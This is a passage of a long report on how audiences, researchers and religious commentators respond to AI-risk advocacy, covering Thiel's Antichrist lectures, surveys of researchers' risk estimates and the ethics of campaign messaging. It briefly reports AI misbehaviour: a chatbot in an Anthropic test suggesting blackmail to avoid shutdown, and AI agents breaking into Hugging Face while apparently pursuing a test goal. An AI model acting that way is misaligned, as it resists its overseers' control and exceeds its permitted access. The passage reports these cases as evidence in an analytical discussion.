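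The bundle groups people who want to build AGI quickly with people who want to forbid it. That is reasonable in a history of ideas, since both groups believe AGI is possible and would decide humanity's future, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between their policies. Gebru and Torres object that AGI's uses are undefined, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They want researchers to give up on AGI and work on systems with defined tasks, which engineers can check for safety. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably welcome it if researchers followed this advice.

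### Does a religious origin make a warning false?

Geraci doesn't claim that the comparison discredits AI-risk advocacy. He thinks the public should debate the theology in these books whether or not their predictions are accurate, because that theology influences why people fund robotics.

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Statistics provides an example. DAIR's page links to an article on how eugenics shaped the field. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but their formulas still work. Similarly, an AI system that escaped its makers' control would be as dangerous in Osaka as in San Francisco, whatever stories people in either city tell about robots.

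The origin of a belief matters more when the belief has no other support. If someone expected an AI catastrophe only because stories about the end of the world feel true, pointing this out would leave them with no reason to expect it. But the case for existential risk also includes arguments about how companies train AI systems, and incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, and critics have to address those directly.

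Geraci has done so in a separate essay, arguing that the leap from a program that answers emails, or a robot that finds its way around, to a godlike machine is greater than enthusiasts admit. His objection is the right kind because it is about machines, though the break-in has made his examples look dated.

A more serious argument that AI-risk claims are false because they resemble religious ones relies on the record of failed prophecies. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, founded in 1919 in Bedford, England, whose members believed Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden and waited there for Jesus to return. The last member died in 2012. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that AI can be seen as a similar project, because human-level machine intelligence always seems to lie in the future.

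This record justifies giving any prediction of the end of the world a low initial probability. But nobody would be alive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record would contain only failures even if some of the dangers had been real. Most of the failed prophets also relied on scripture or revelation, so their mistakes are weak evidence about forecasts based on how machines behave. Failed forecasts by AI researchers are a fairer comparison. There have been enough of them to justify distrusting a precise date for AGI, but AGI could still be dangerous if it arrived later than predicted.

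### What if the movement did behave like a sect?

The charge that AI-risk advocates behave like a sect concerns how they treat evidence and one another. Critics often cite a 2010 episode on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rational argument that Yudkowsky founded. A member suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, an idea that closely resembles hell. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers psychological damage.

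But one moderator's decision 16 years ago is weak evidence about a movement that now includes Turing Award winners, AI company employees and a Franciscan friar.

If the charge were true, the members' agreement would be weaker evidence. For example, a listener might think there is a 1% chance that the danger is real, then hear ten experts warn about it, each twice as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the experts reached their views independently, the rule for updating odds given earlier doubles the odds ten times, from 1:99 to about 10:1, which is a 91% chance. If nine of them are only repeating the tenth, the odds double once and the chance is 2%.

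Discovering that the ten experts belong to a sect should therefore lower the listener's estimate from 91% to about 2%, but not below the original 1%, because a nearly worthless warning is not evidence of safety. Real experts fall between these extremes, since they make up their own minds but have often read the same books. A listener who distrusts the whole movement can still use evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as OpenAI's own account of the break-in.

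Some advocates concede part of the charge. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless it keeps resisting. In *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007), he argued that flying-saucer cults are no evidence against aliens, because such cults would exist whether or not aliens did. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei complained that many public figures who discuss AI risk, as well as company leaders, talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms.

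Yudkowsky's point about flying saucers is a good answer to people who think a cultish movement must be wrong about AI. It doesn't show that the movement's judgement is sound, since a group can understand groupthink and still suffer from it. Better evidence of sound judgement would be members who disagreed in public without losing their standing, or forecasters who admitted that a predicted date had passed and changed their estimates.

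### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel uses religion against AI-risk advocates in almost the opposite way. Speaking from his own Christian faith, he accuses them of serving the Antichrist rather than of inventing a religion.

In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel gave four lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Tickets cost $200 and phones were banned, according to Michaelson's *Peter Thiel’s Surprisingly Simple Antichrist*, but recordings reached journalists. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) quotes him as saying that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gizmodo pointed out that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky's work. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist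 Lectures* (2025) reports that he called the two of them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because they "argue for world government to stop science".

Thiel starts from a biblical warning in the First Letter to the Thessalonians that destruction will come when people are promising "peace and safety". He expects the Antichrist to gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He thinks people terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI will accept a world government that offers to protect them, and that the Antichrist will take it over. On this view, people who warn about catastrophe are helping the Antichrist, whatever their intentions.

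All of this could be true even if the danger from AI is real. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a July 2026 essay in First Things written with Sam Wolfe, Thiel lists AI among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky about which danger is worse.

Without the Antichrist, this is the familiar political argument that an authority strong enough to stop everyone from building something could also oppress them. Campaigners for a worldwide ban on superintelligence need to answer it. They could reply that countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty without forming a world government, although computing might be harder to monitor than uranium.

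Thiel's theology makes AI regulation harder to discuss. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss any AI regulation in good faith. Thiel's July essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI and mentions AI only in passing, although Lichtenberg presents it as an attack on people who would regulate technology. Thiel made his case against AI-risk advocates in his lectures.

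### How audiences received the lectures

Some conservative Christians were sympathetic. In the evangelical magazine WORLD, Jerry Bowyer, an economist who had followed Thiel's thinking for about 15 years, defended the lectures as a warning against giving up freedom for safety. He took them to mean that people fear Armageddon too much and the Antichrist too little (WORLD, *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*). Farrow (2026), himself a critic, reports in *Corrupting the Katechon* that an earlier essay by Thiel and Wolfe was the second most popular article of 2025 in First Things, a conservative religious journal, though its popularity doesn't prove that readers agreed with it.

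Catholic commentators were mostly hostile when Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. Benanti had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, so he might count as a legionnaire himself. He published an essay that called Thiel's thought an "American heresy" and asked in its subtitle whether Thiel should be burned at the stake. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) says it is unclear whether this was a joke. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reports that a newspaper owned by Italian bishops accused Thiel of applying the word Antichrist to "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress". Catholic universities initially linked to the event later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

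The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro took Thiel's lectures more seriously than most critics did. In *Peter Thiel in Rome*, Spadaro (2026) agrees that technology could become an instrument of total control and that peace can hide injustice. But he objects that Thiel's remedies, such as faster technology and less regulation, would make the tyranny Thiel fears more likely. Thiel also helped found Palantir, whose surveillance systems a tyrant could use.

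In June 2026 Thiel told an audience in Aspen, Colorado, that Pope Leo was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists", because his encyclical might slow American AI but not China's. The audience laughed. *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley* (2026), published by the Catholic outlet Word on Fire, had already rejected both the view that AI will destroy humanity and Thiel's theory about the Antichrist. It recalled that people had previously identified the Antichrist as Nero, Napoleon and Mikhail Gorbachev.

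Secular audiences were divided too. Reason, a libertarian magazine, found the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". Lonsdale, who is not a neutral judge because he co-founded Palantir with Thiel, asked readers to "consider the source" in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Italian members of parliament complained of "scandalous ideas", and the cartoon *South Park* mocked Thiel. Lichtenberg noted that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. This resemblance is a good reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, just as a religious origin doesn't refute a warning about AI.

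These reactions seem to have matched people's politics more closely than their faith, since a secular libertarian and a conservative evangelical both liked parts of the lectures. But the reactions come from writers, scholars and politicians, and there appears to be no poll of ordinary churchgoers' views on the lectures.

### What the label may do to listeners

Secular people who hear AI-risk advocacy called a religion may take this to mean that advocates believe without evidence. Religious people are unlikely to think faith is irrational, but they may take the comparison to mean that advocates hold a rival faith, with its own account of how the world ends and how people can be saved.

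Religious writers already describe AI-risk advocacy in religious terms. Woodward (2026), in *Building God, Fearing Doom*, introduces a Religion News Service podcast on the "belief systems" behind the AI race, including those of people who expect doom. Schneider (2026), in *Pope Leo and the AI apocalypses*, argues that countering the secular apocalypses of AI culture is a central theme of Leo's encyclical. A Catholic who accepted this reading could support Leo's call for a slower pace and still dismiss Yudkowsky as a false prophet.

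The label could affect former believers in another way. Michael Christensen, who grew up with evangelical preaching about the end times, wrote for USC Dornsife that he thought he had outgrown that language until it came back through Silicon Valley. He was writing about Thiel, but a warning from Yudkowsky might remind someone like him of the same sermons.

Some of the resemblance to religion may also come from listeners. Farsight's *Deus in Machina*, an interview with Singler, points out that ideas about destiny and the end of the world are older than computers, and that people use familiar ideas to explain what AI means. Newspapers can therefore report an engineer's dry talk about losing control of AI systems as a prophecy.

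No published study appears to have measured whether calling AI-risk advocacy a religion reduces trust in it. The nearest evidence comes from Rethink Priorities, which collected people's reasons for rejecting the 2023 extinction statement. Resemblance to a religion was not among the main themes. Perhaps the comparison matters more to commentators than to the public, or few people had heard it by then.

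Researchers could measure the effect of the "cult" label by showing three sets of participants the same warning from the same advocacy group. They would tell the first set that critics call the group a doomsday cult, tell the second that critics call it alarmist, and tell the third nothing about critics. The "alarmist" version is necessary because any insult might reduce trust. A fourth set would read no warning. The researchers would then ask participants how much they trust the advocates and, separately, how likely they think a catastrophe is. It is reasonable to trust an alleged cult less. But if people who read the "cult" version thought a catastrophe less likely than people who read no warning did, they would be treating the label as evidence that AI is safe.

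## How do AI researchers and engineers respond to risk arguments?

Unlike most people, machine learning researchers can check some of the claims in a warning about AI themselves. If a campaigner claims that a model deceived its testers, they can read the test, look for flaws in it and perhaps run it again. But nobody can test a superintelligence, so researchers have to judge the argument that AI could cause human extinction by its reasoning.

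AI researchers also have a professional stake in the answer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. A doctoral student said that academics who talk about runaway AI progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company scientist thought academics feared losing funding. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that company laboratories have reasons to exaggerate what their systems will do because they answer to investors.

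Many researchers have also heard the warning before, so a talk that startles a newcomer may tell them nothing new.

### A Harvard audience, before and after

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised objections, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports their answers.

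The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because the median could only jump from one range to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range.

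| How much people had heard of the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 (60%) | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 (39%) | 3 (10%) | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 (22%) | 1 (3%) | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0 | 2 (20%) | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject and moved up.

The survey's "experts" were people who said they knew the arguments at expert level, and they did not necessarily build AI. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, in any field. The survey is therefore better evidence about people who have heard the argument before than about AI researchers.

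The 20% of experts who moved down were two people out of ten. If each had been equally likely to move either way, both would have moved down a quarter of the time. The absence of upward moves isn't remarkable either, since it would occur about 8% of the time if experts had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people who had heard a great deal. The evidence is much stronger for the pattern across all the groups, where people who had heard more moved less.

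This doesn't show that experts found the argument weak. Someone who already knows a good argument has taken it into account, so hearing it again shouldn't change their mind. But people who know the argument may also know more counterarguments. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts found the objections more useful, such as the possibility that language models will be easier to align because they learn from human writing. All the groups started with similar estimates, and by the end the people who knew least tended to give the highest ones. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most.

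The audience was unusual, since people who dismiss the idea of extinction from AI seldom attend talks about it. Forty people answered only the first survey, perhaps because some left unimpressed. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Agreement could therefore rise by at most 7 points, a limit known as a ceiling effect, and it rose by 3. The ceiling probably doesn't explain why the experts' risk estimates didn't rise, since those estimates hadn't started significantly higher than other people's.

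Soares was studying the effect of his own talk and had no comparison group. Although they answered anonymously, some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what answer he hoped for.

### What researchers thought in 2022 and 2023

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates asked them about the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both. Some expected engineers to solve these problems in the normal course of their work, or testers to catch them before release, while others pointed out that people don't always do what they are supposed to either.

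About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Many therefore knew that people were worried about AI without knowing much about the reasons. When Gates contacted them again five or six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% that it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are encouraging for campaigners who have time to talk to researchers individually, but the researchers were judging their own change of mind and reporting it to their interviewer.

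Gates and Collin Burns then showed 28 conference authors eight introductions to AI safety. Participants preferred technical pieces written by and for machine learning researchers. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt on how AI systems change as they grow ranked first, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on power-seeking AI ranked last. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and too much emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

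People rated how much they liked a piece, agreed with it and learned from it, so the ratings don't show whether it made anyone more worried about AI. One commenter pointed out that the winning series spends little time explaining AI risk, so an article that never mentioned the subject could have won. The study also can't separate the effect of a text's style from that of its author's reputation. Carlsmith's argument might have done better under a famous engineer's name.

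In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), with 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues. On the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted, the median risk estimate among 1,321 respondents was 5%, while the mean was 16.2% because some gave very large estimates. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Many were also hopeful, with 68% considering good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones.

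The same survey gives reason not to take such numbers too literally. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but their date for a 50% chance of machines being able to do every occupation was 2116. The answers are 69 years apart even though the two events are nearly the same. Nobody has shown that the extinction estimates are equally unstable, but there is no obvious reason why researchers should be better at those.

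Researchers' views may have changed a good deal since 2023, but the survey remains the usual benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of the same 1,321 people. Other recent work has had different aims. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts on which risks should come first.

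### Do sceptics know less about the argument?

People in the field call their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out why these estimates differ so much. Field emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111, mostly academics.

Respondents' beliefs tended to cluster around two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch off. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. But many people didn't fully share either view. Of all respondents, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, so campaigners shouldn't treat everyone who says the risks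 are exaggerated as an opponent.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the claim that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among respondents who knew about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

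This evidence is weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion (the square of the correlation). The cause could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and rejected the sceptical statements, which would produce some of the correlation by itself.

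Field also ran an experiment in which each person read one randomly chosen passage: a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. None of the passages clearly changed anyone's views. But only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 per passage. If Field compared only their final answers, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi found effects of at most 0.28 points in the general public, so Field could easily have missed an effect of that size.

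### Company laboratories and universities

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who talked mainly about the automation of AI research. An AI system that could do this work might design a better system, which would design a better one still, a process called an intelligence explosion. Twenty of the researchers called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviews don't show how common this view is in the field, because 182 people had received invitations and ten of the 25 came through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme.

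In interviews, scientists at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the danger. One recalled earlier arguments against rapid progress and said "they just turned out to be false". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough.

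The company scientists may be more worried than the university scientists because they see new models first. But scientists who expect rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for a company, so the two groups might disagree even if they saw the same evidence.

By September 2026 the subject had become more respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among its co-authors, along with well-known academics such as Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto. A doctoral student who raises the question can now cite them. The paper doesn't show how many ordinary academics share their concern.

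### Arguments, demonstrations and incidents

No published experiment seems to have compared how researchers respond to a philosophical argument, a test result and a real incident. Scattered findings suggest that they prefer evidence they can examine. Some of the people Gates interviewed in 2022 said they would want to see examples of the problem in existing systems before working on it. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees what would change their minds about automated research. Eight mentioned how well AI writes code, and five mentioned demonstrations such as the discovery of a new algorithm.

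Most of those demonstrations would show that AI is capable, which is only part of the case for risk. Writing 10,000 lines of correct code, for example, doesn't show that a system tends to disobey. The Hugging Face break-in was evidence of both ability and unwanted behaviour, and it was not confined to a test report. But it is much harder to check than an experiment, because outsiders can't repeat it and depend on what OpenAI let the investigators see.

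Employees who commented on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement, mentioned all of these kinds of evidence. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Dawn Song, also at Meta, cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited weaknesses in real software. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training for Anthropic's models, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. Joseph was describing his own job, and few campaigners can offer such first-hand evidence.

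### What the employees' letter can show

The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic.

The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* were a small minority at their companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, or 4% overall. Nobody knows what the other 96% thought. Some will have disagreed, and others may have agreed but not heard about the letter or not wanted to sign. Not all the signatories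 were researchers. A copy of the list from the first day includes a recruiter, a content producer and people in sales.

Campaigners can reasonably take the letter as a sign that concern has become easier to express inside AI companies. It is weaker evidence that employees have changed their minds, because the same people might have signed the same text in 2023 if anyone had asked them. The request was also milder than the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause that year.

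Signing the letter also required little defiance, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios notes that on 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Some employees may have felt free to say what they had long believed, and others may have wanted to please their managers. On the first day, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some still saw a risk in using their names.

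The total number of signatories also includes people who disagreed with one another, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde of OpenAI was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown soon.

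Soares thought the letter was too soft. He complained that "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to machines replacing humanity, and that readers would probably assume the former. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. If he is right, the letter is poor evidence of what its supporters think about extinction, which it never mentions.

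### The technical sceptics

Some of the most accomplished people in AI are not persuaded by these arguments. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the risk ranging from 0% (the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun) to about 50% (Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). A campaigner who quotes only Hinton will not impress a researcher who knows LeCun's view.

LeCun has long argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so machines won't have it unless somebody builds it in. One of Field's respondents similarly wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". The usual reply is that a machine can seek power without wishing for it, because almost any task is easier to finish with more access and without interruption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, seem to have been trying to pass a test. A sceptic could answer that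 this was a fault in one company's set-up and that engineers can correct such faults, as they have in other technologies.

The researcher François Chollet doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues summarise the objection as one about fundamental limits or diminishing returns, which a simple model can illustrate. Suppose the first round of AI-led research improves a system by 10 units, and each later round brings r times as much improvement as the one before. If r is less than 1, then

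total improvement = 10 ÷ (1 − r).

Progress levels off after 20 units if r is 0.5 and after 100 if r is 0.9, but it never levels off if r is 1 or more. Chollet is in effect arguing that r is below 1. Even if he is right, a process that levels off at 100 units could still produce something people can't control. Joseph, who sees this research from the inside, wrote that he was "not sure if or where it tops out".

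Other sceptics object to how advocates forecast. After reading a passage with projections of AI progress, one of Field's respondents criticised its author for extrapolating "naively from a graph". By the same logic, the respondent wrote, transistors would eventually become impossibly small. This is a fair criticism of anyone who confidently predicts a date for AGI. But a trend can continue for a long time before it stops, and expecting it to stop soon is also a forecast. The employees avoid this problem in their letter by asking only for the means to slow down if progress does accelerate.

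Another respondent said that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all", and only 27% agreed that existing methods could produce AGI. That was before systems built with those methods were "making frontier math breakthroughs", as Shantanu Jain, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, put it. Advocates can also reply, as one respondent did, that warnings about catastrophic risk were never only about language models.

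Sceptics in 2022 expected testing to catch dangerous behaviour before release. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, answered in his comment on the letter that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". A sceptic who accepts this might still think that better tests will come in time. The two would then disagree about how fast testing and AI will each improve, which they could investigate together.

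## When does outreach look manipulative, and what does that cost?

People who can't judge a technical argument about AI can still notice when someone seems to be manipulating them. In March 2026 several child-safety groups received emails that asked them to back proposals from the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition but didn't mention OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Group pushing age verification requirements for AI*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that OpenAI was the coalition's biggest funder, perhaps its only one, and that some groups had given their support without knowing this. One nonprofit leader called it "a very grimy feeling", and at least two members later left the coalition, according to *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure*.

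The members who left had learned nothing new about the proposals. They had learned who was asking.

### How a listener turns against a message

In 1994, the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea of persuasion knowledge, which is what people believe about the motives and tactics of those trying to persuade them. A listener notices a tactic, such as a name missing from an email, and infers a motive, perhaps that OpenAI wanted child-safety groups to be the public face of rules it could accept. The listener then discounts the message ("these proposals are probably weaker than they sound"), the messenger ("I won't open their next email") or the whole cause ("child-safety campaigns are company fronts").

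A sender can follow a failed message with a better one, but will struggle to do so after losing the audience's trust. If people turn against the cause, it also harms campaigners who did nothing wrong.

Listeners can also suspect manipulation where there isn't any. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that wealthy technology investors have spread the idea, despite a lack of evidence, that China pays Americans to oppose data centres.

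Reactance is resistance that arises when people feel a message is pushing them, even if they don't suspect the speaker's motives. A smoker may trust her doctor completely and still light up after the third lecture. She feels the lecture threatens her freedom to choose, so she gets annoyed, thinks of counterarguments and reasserts that freedom by refusing. In an experiment the psychologists James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders reported in 1976, a sign in university lavatories that sternly forbade writing on the walls attracted more graffiti than one that politely asked people not to.

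Naming a sponsor can ease a listener's suspicion, but it doesn't reduce reactance, the resistance people feel when someone pressures them. If a campaigner admits on the doorstep that an AI-risk group pays her, then won't leave until the householder signs, she has been honest but will still infuriate the householder.

### Experiments on hidden sponsors and one-sided messages

Most experiments on these reactions don't concern AI, and none of those described here tested a warning about AI catastrophe. But they suggest that people often don't notice the tactic. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a paid advertisement presented as an online article. Fewer than 8% recognised it as an advertisement, and those who did tended to think less of it.

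Astroturfing, or presenting a funded, organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling, can work for the same reason. Cho and colleagues, in *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011), found that people who used fake grassroots websites became less certain that humans cause global warming than people who used genuine ones. Pfau and colleagues (2007) found that company front groups could move opinion towards their sponsors' side, but that exposing them hurt the sponsors' reputations.

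Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) measured the effect of a different sort of disclosure more precisely. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, they gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. But support for the policy fell by only 0.022 points, which could easily be chance, and the data make a fall of more than about 0.11 points unlikely.

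Half the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI. Based on the published figures, the note lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal. Nobody seems to have tested whether sponsorship works the same way. If it does, a speaker might lose less credibility by explaining a grant at the start than by mentioning it in small print at the end.

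The experiment also varied whether the article gave only the policy's benefits or also its drawbacks. Readers were less interested in the policy after the one-sided version. The ChatGPT note reduced perceived accuracy by about the same amount for both versions. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that people generally trust one-sided messages less. But in informal polls by AI Impacts, people seemed to lower their estimates of AI risk when they saw counterarguments. A speaker who presents both sides may therefore be trusted more but persuade people somewhat less.

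### Tailoring the wording

Critics of message testing complain that campaigners end up saying whatever works. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) gives a good example. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, posted one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail as a way to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail buried in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

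Spartz could reply that the detail was real and that every title leaves something out. Teachers and doctors also choose words their listeners will understand, and testing a message can improve it without making it less true. After participants said the line about AI making people dumber didn't describe them, Engagious cut it from its script. But "murder" in a title may lead people to expect a death, and nobody died in the experiment. A viewer who reads the paper afterwards might reasonably feel tricked, even though Spartz didn't invent anything.

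Political advertising shows a more troubling kind of tailoring. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns before the November midterm elections. Super PACs are groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, opposes regulation that it thinks would hold AI back. Its money paid for one advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". It gave $20 million each to a group that targets Democratic voters and one that targets Republicans.

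Public First Action, which wants AI safeguards and has received $40 million from Anthropic, did much the same in Texas, where one super PAC it funds backed a Republican and another backed a Democrat. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI.

Each ad may have described its candidate accurately, and a group with a single cause has good reason to want allies in both parties. But voters heard about Trump, while the sponsor was paying to advance a position on AI. A campaigner who talks to Baptists about dominion and to trade unionists about jobs, and asks both to support the same law, also tailors the message, but both audiences know what they are supporting.

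### Starting with jobs or children

Campaigners have practical reasons not to open with extinction. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised study in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100, which is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's results. The post also contrasts the campaign group PauseAI's largest protest, attended by about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition of more than 1,800 signatures that stopped a data centre near a small town in Pennsylvania. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes a minute and the townspeople had a particular building to stop.

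The charge against this approach is bait and switch. A mother might come to a church hall to hear about chatbots and teenagers, agree with everything, and learn only at the end that the organisers want her to help ban superintelligence. She may then decide that the talk about teenagers was only a way to get her into the room, and begin to doubt what she heard even though it was true.

The organisers can answer that they care about both, and that people usually learn new ideas by starting from familiar ones. Jobs are also the main subject for some communicators' audiences. Janet Oganah, who makes TikTok videos under the name JatGPT, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people outside San Francisco may be starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way".

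Outsiders can look for evidence that the first concern is sincere, such as whether the group would support a child-safety bill that did nothing about superintelligence, and whether it spends any money on children after the talk. If it does neither, parents can fairly conclude that the organisers brought up their children only to get their attention.

Organisers can also misuse support after winning it. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute said that Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders are fighting for the same thing on AI. Public figures, labour unions and a conservative think tank have endorsed a shared declaration of priorities such as keeping humans in charge. Endorsing it doesn't mean they share the movement's worst fears, so a campaigner who later counted them as people who fear extinction from AI would misrepresent them.

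Some advocates begin with the frightening part. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports and tells them, "I think we might all die." He says they usually want to hear more. Those who don't can end the conversation, so this is poor evidence about the public. But people who hear that opening have little reason to accuse Ladish later of hiding what he wanted to talk about.

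### Paying someone else to carry the message

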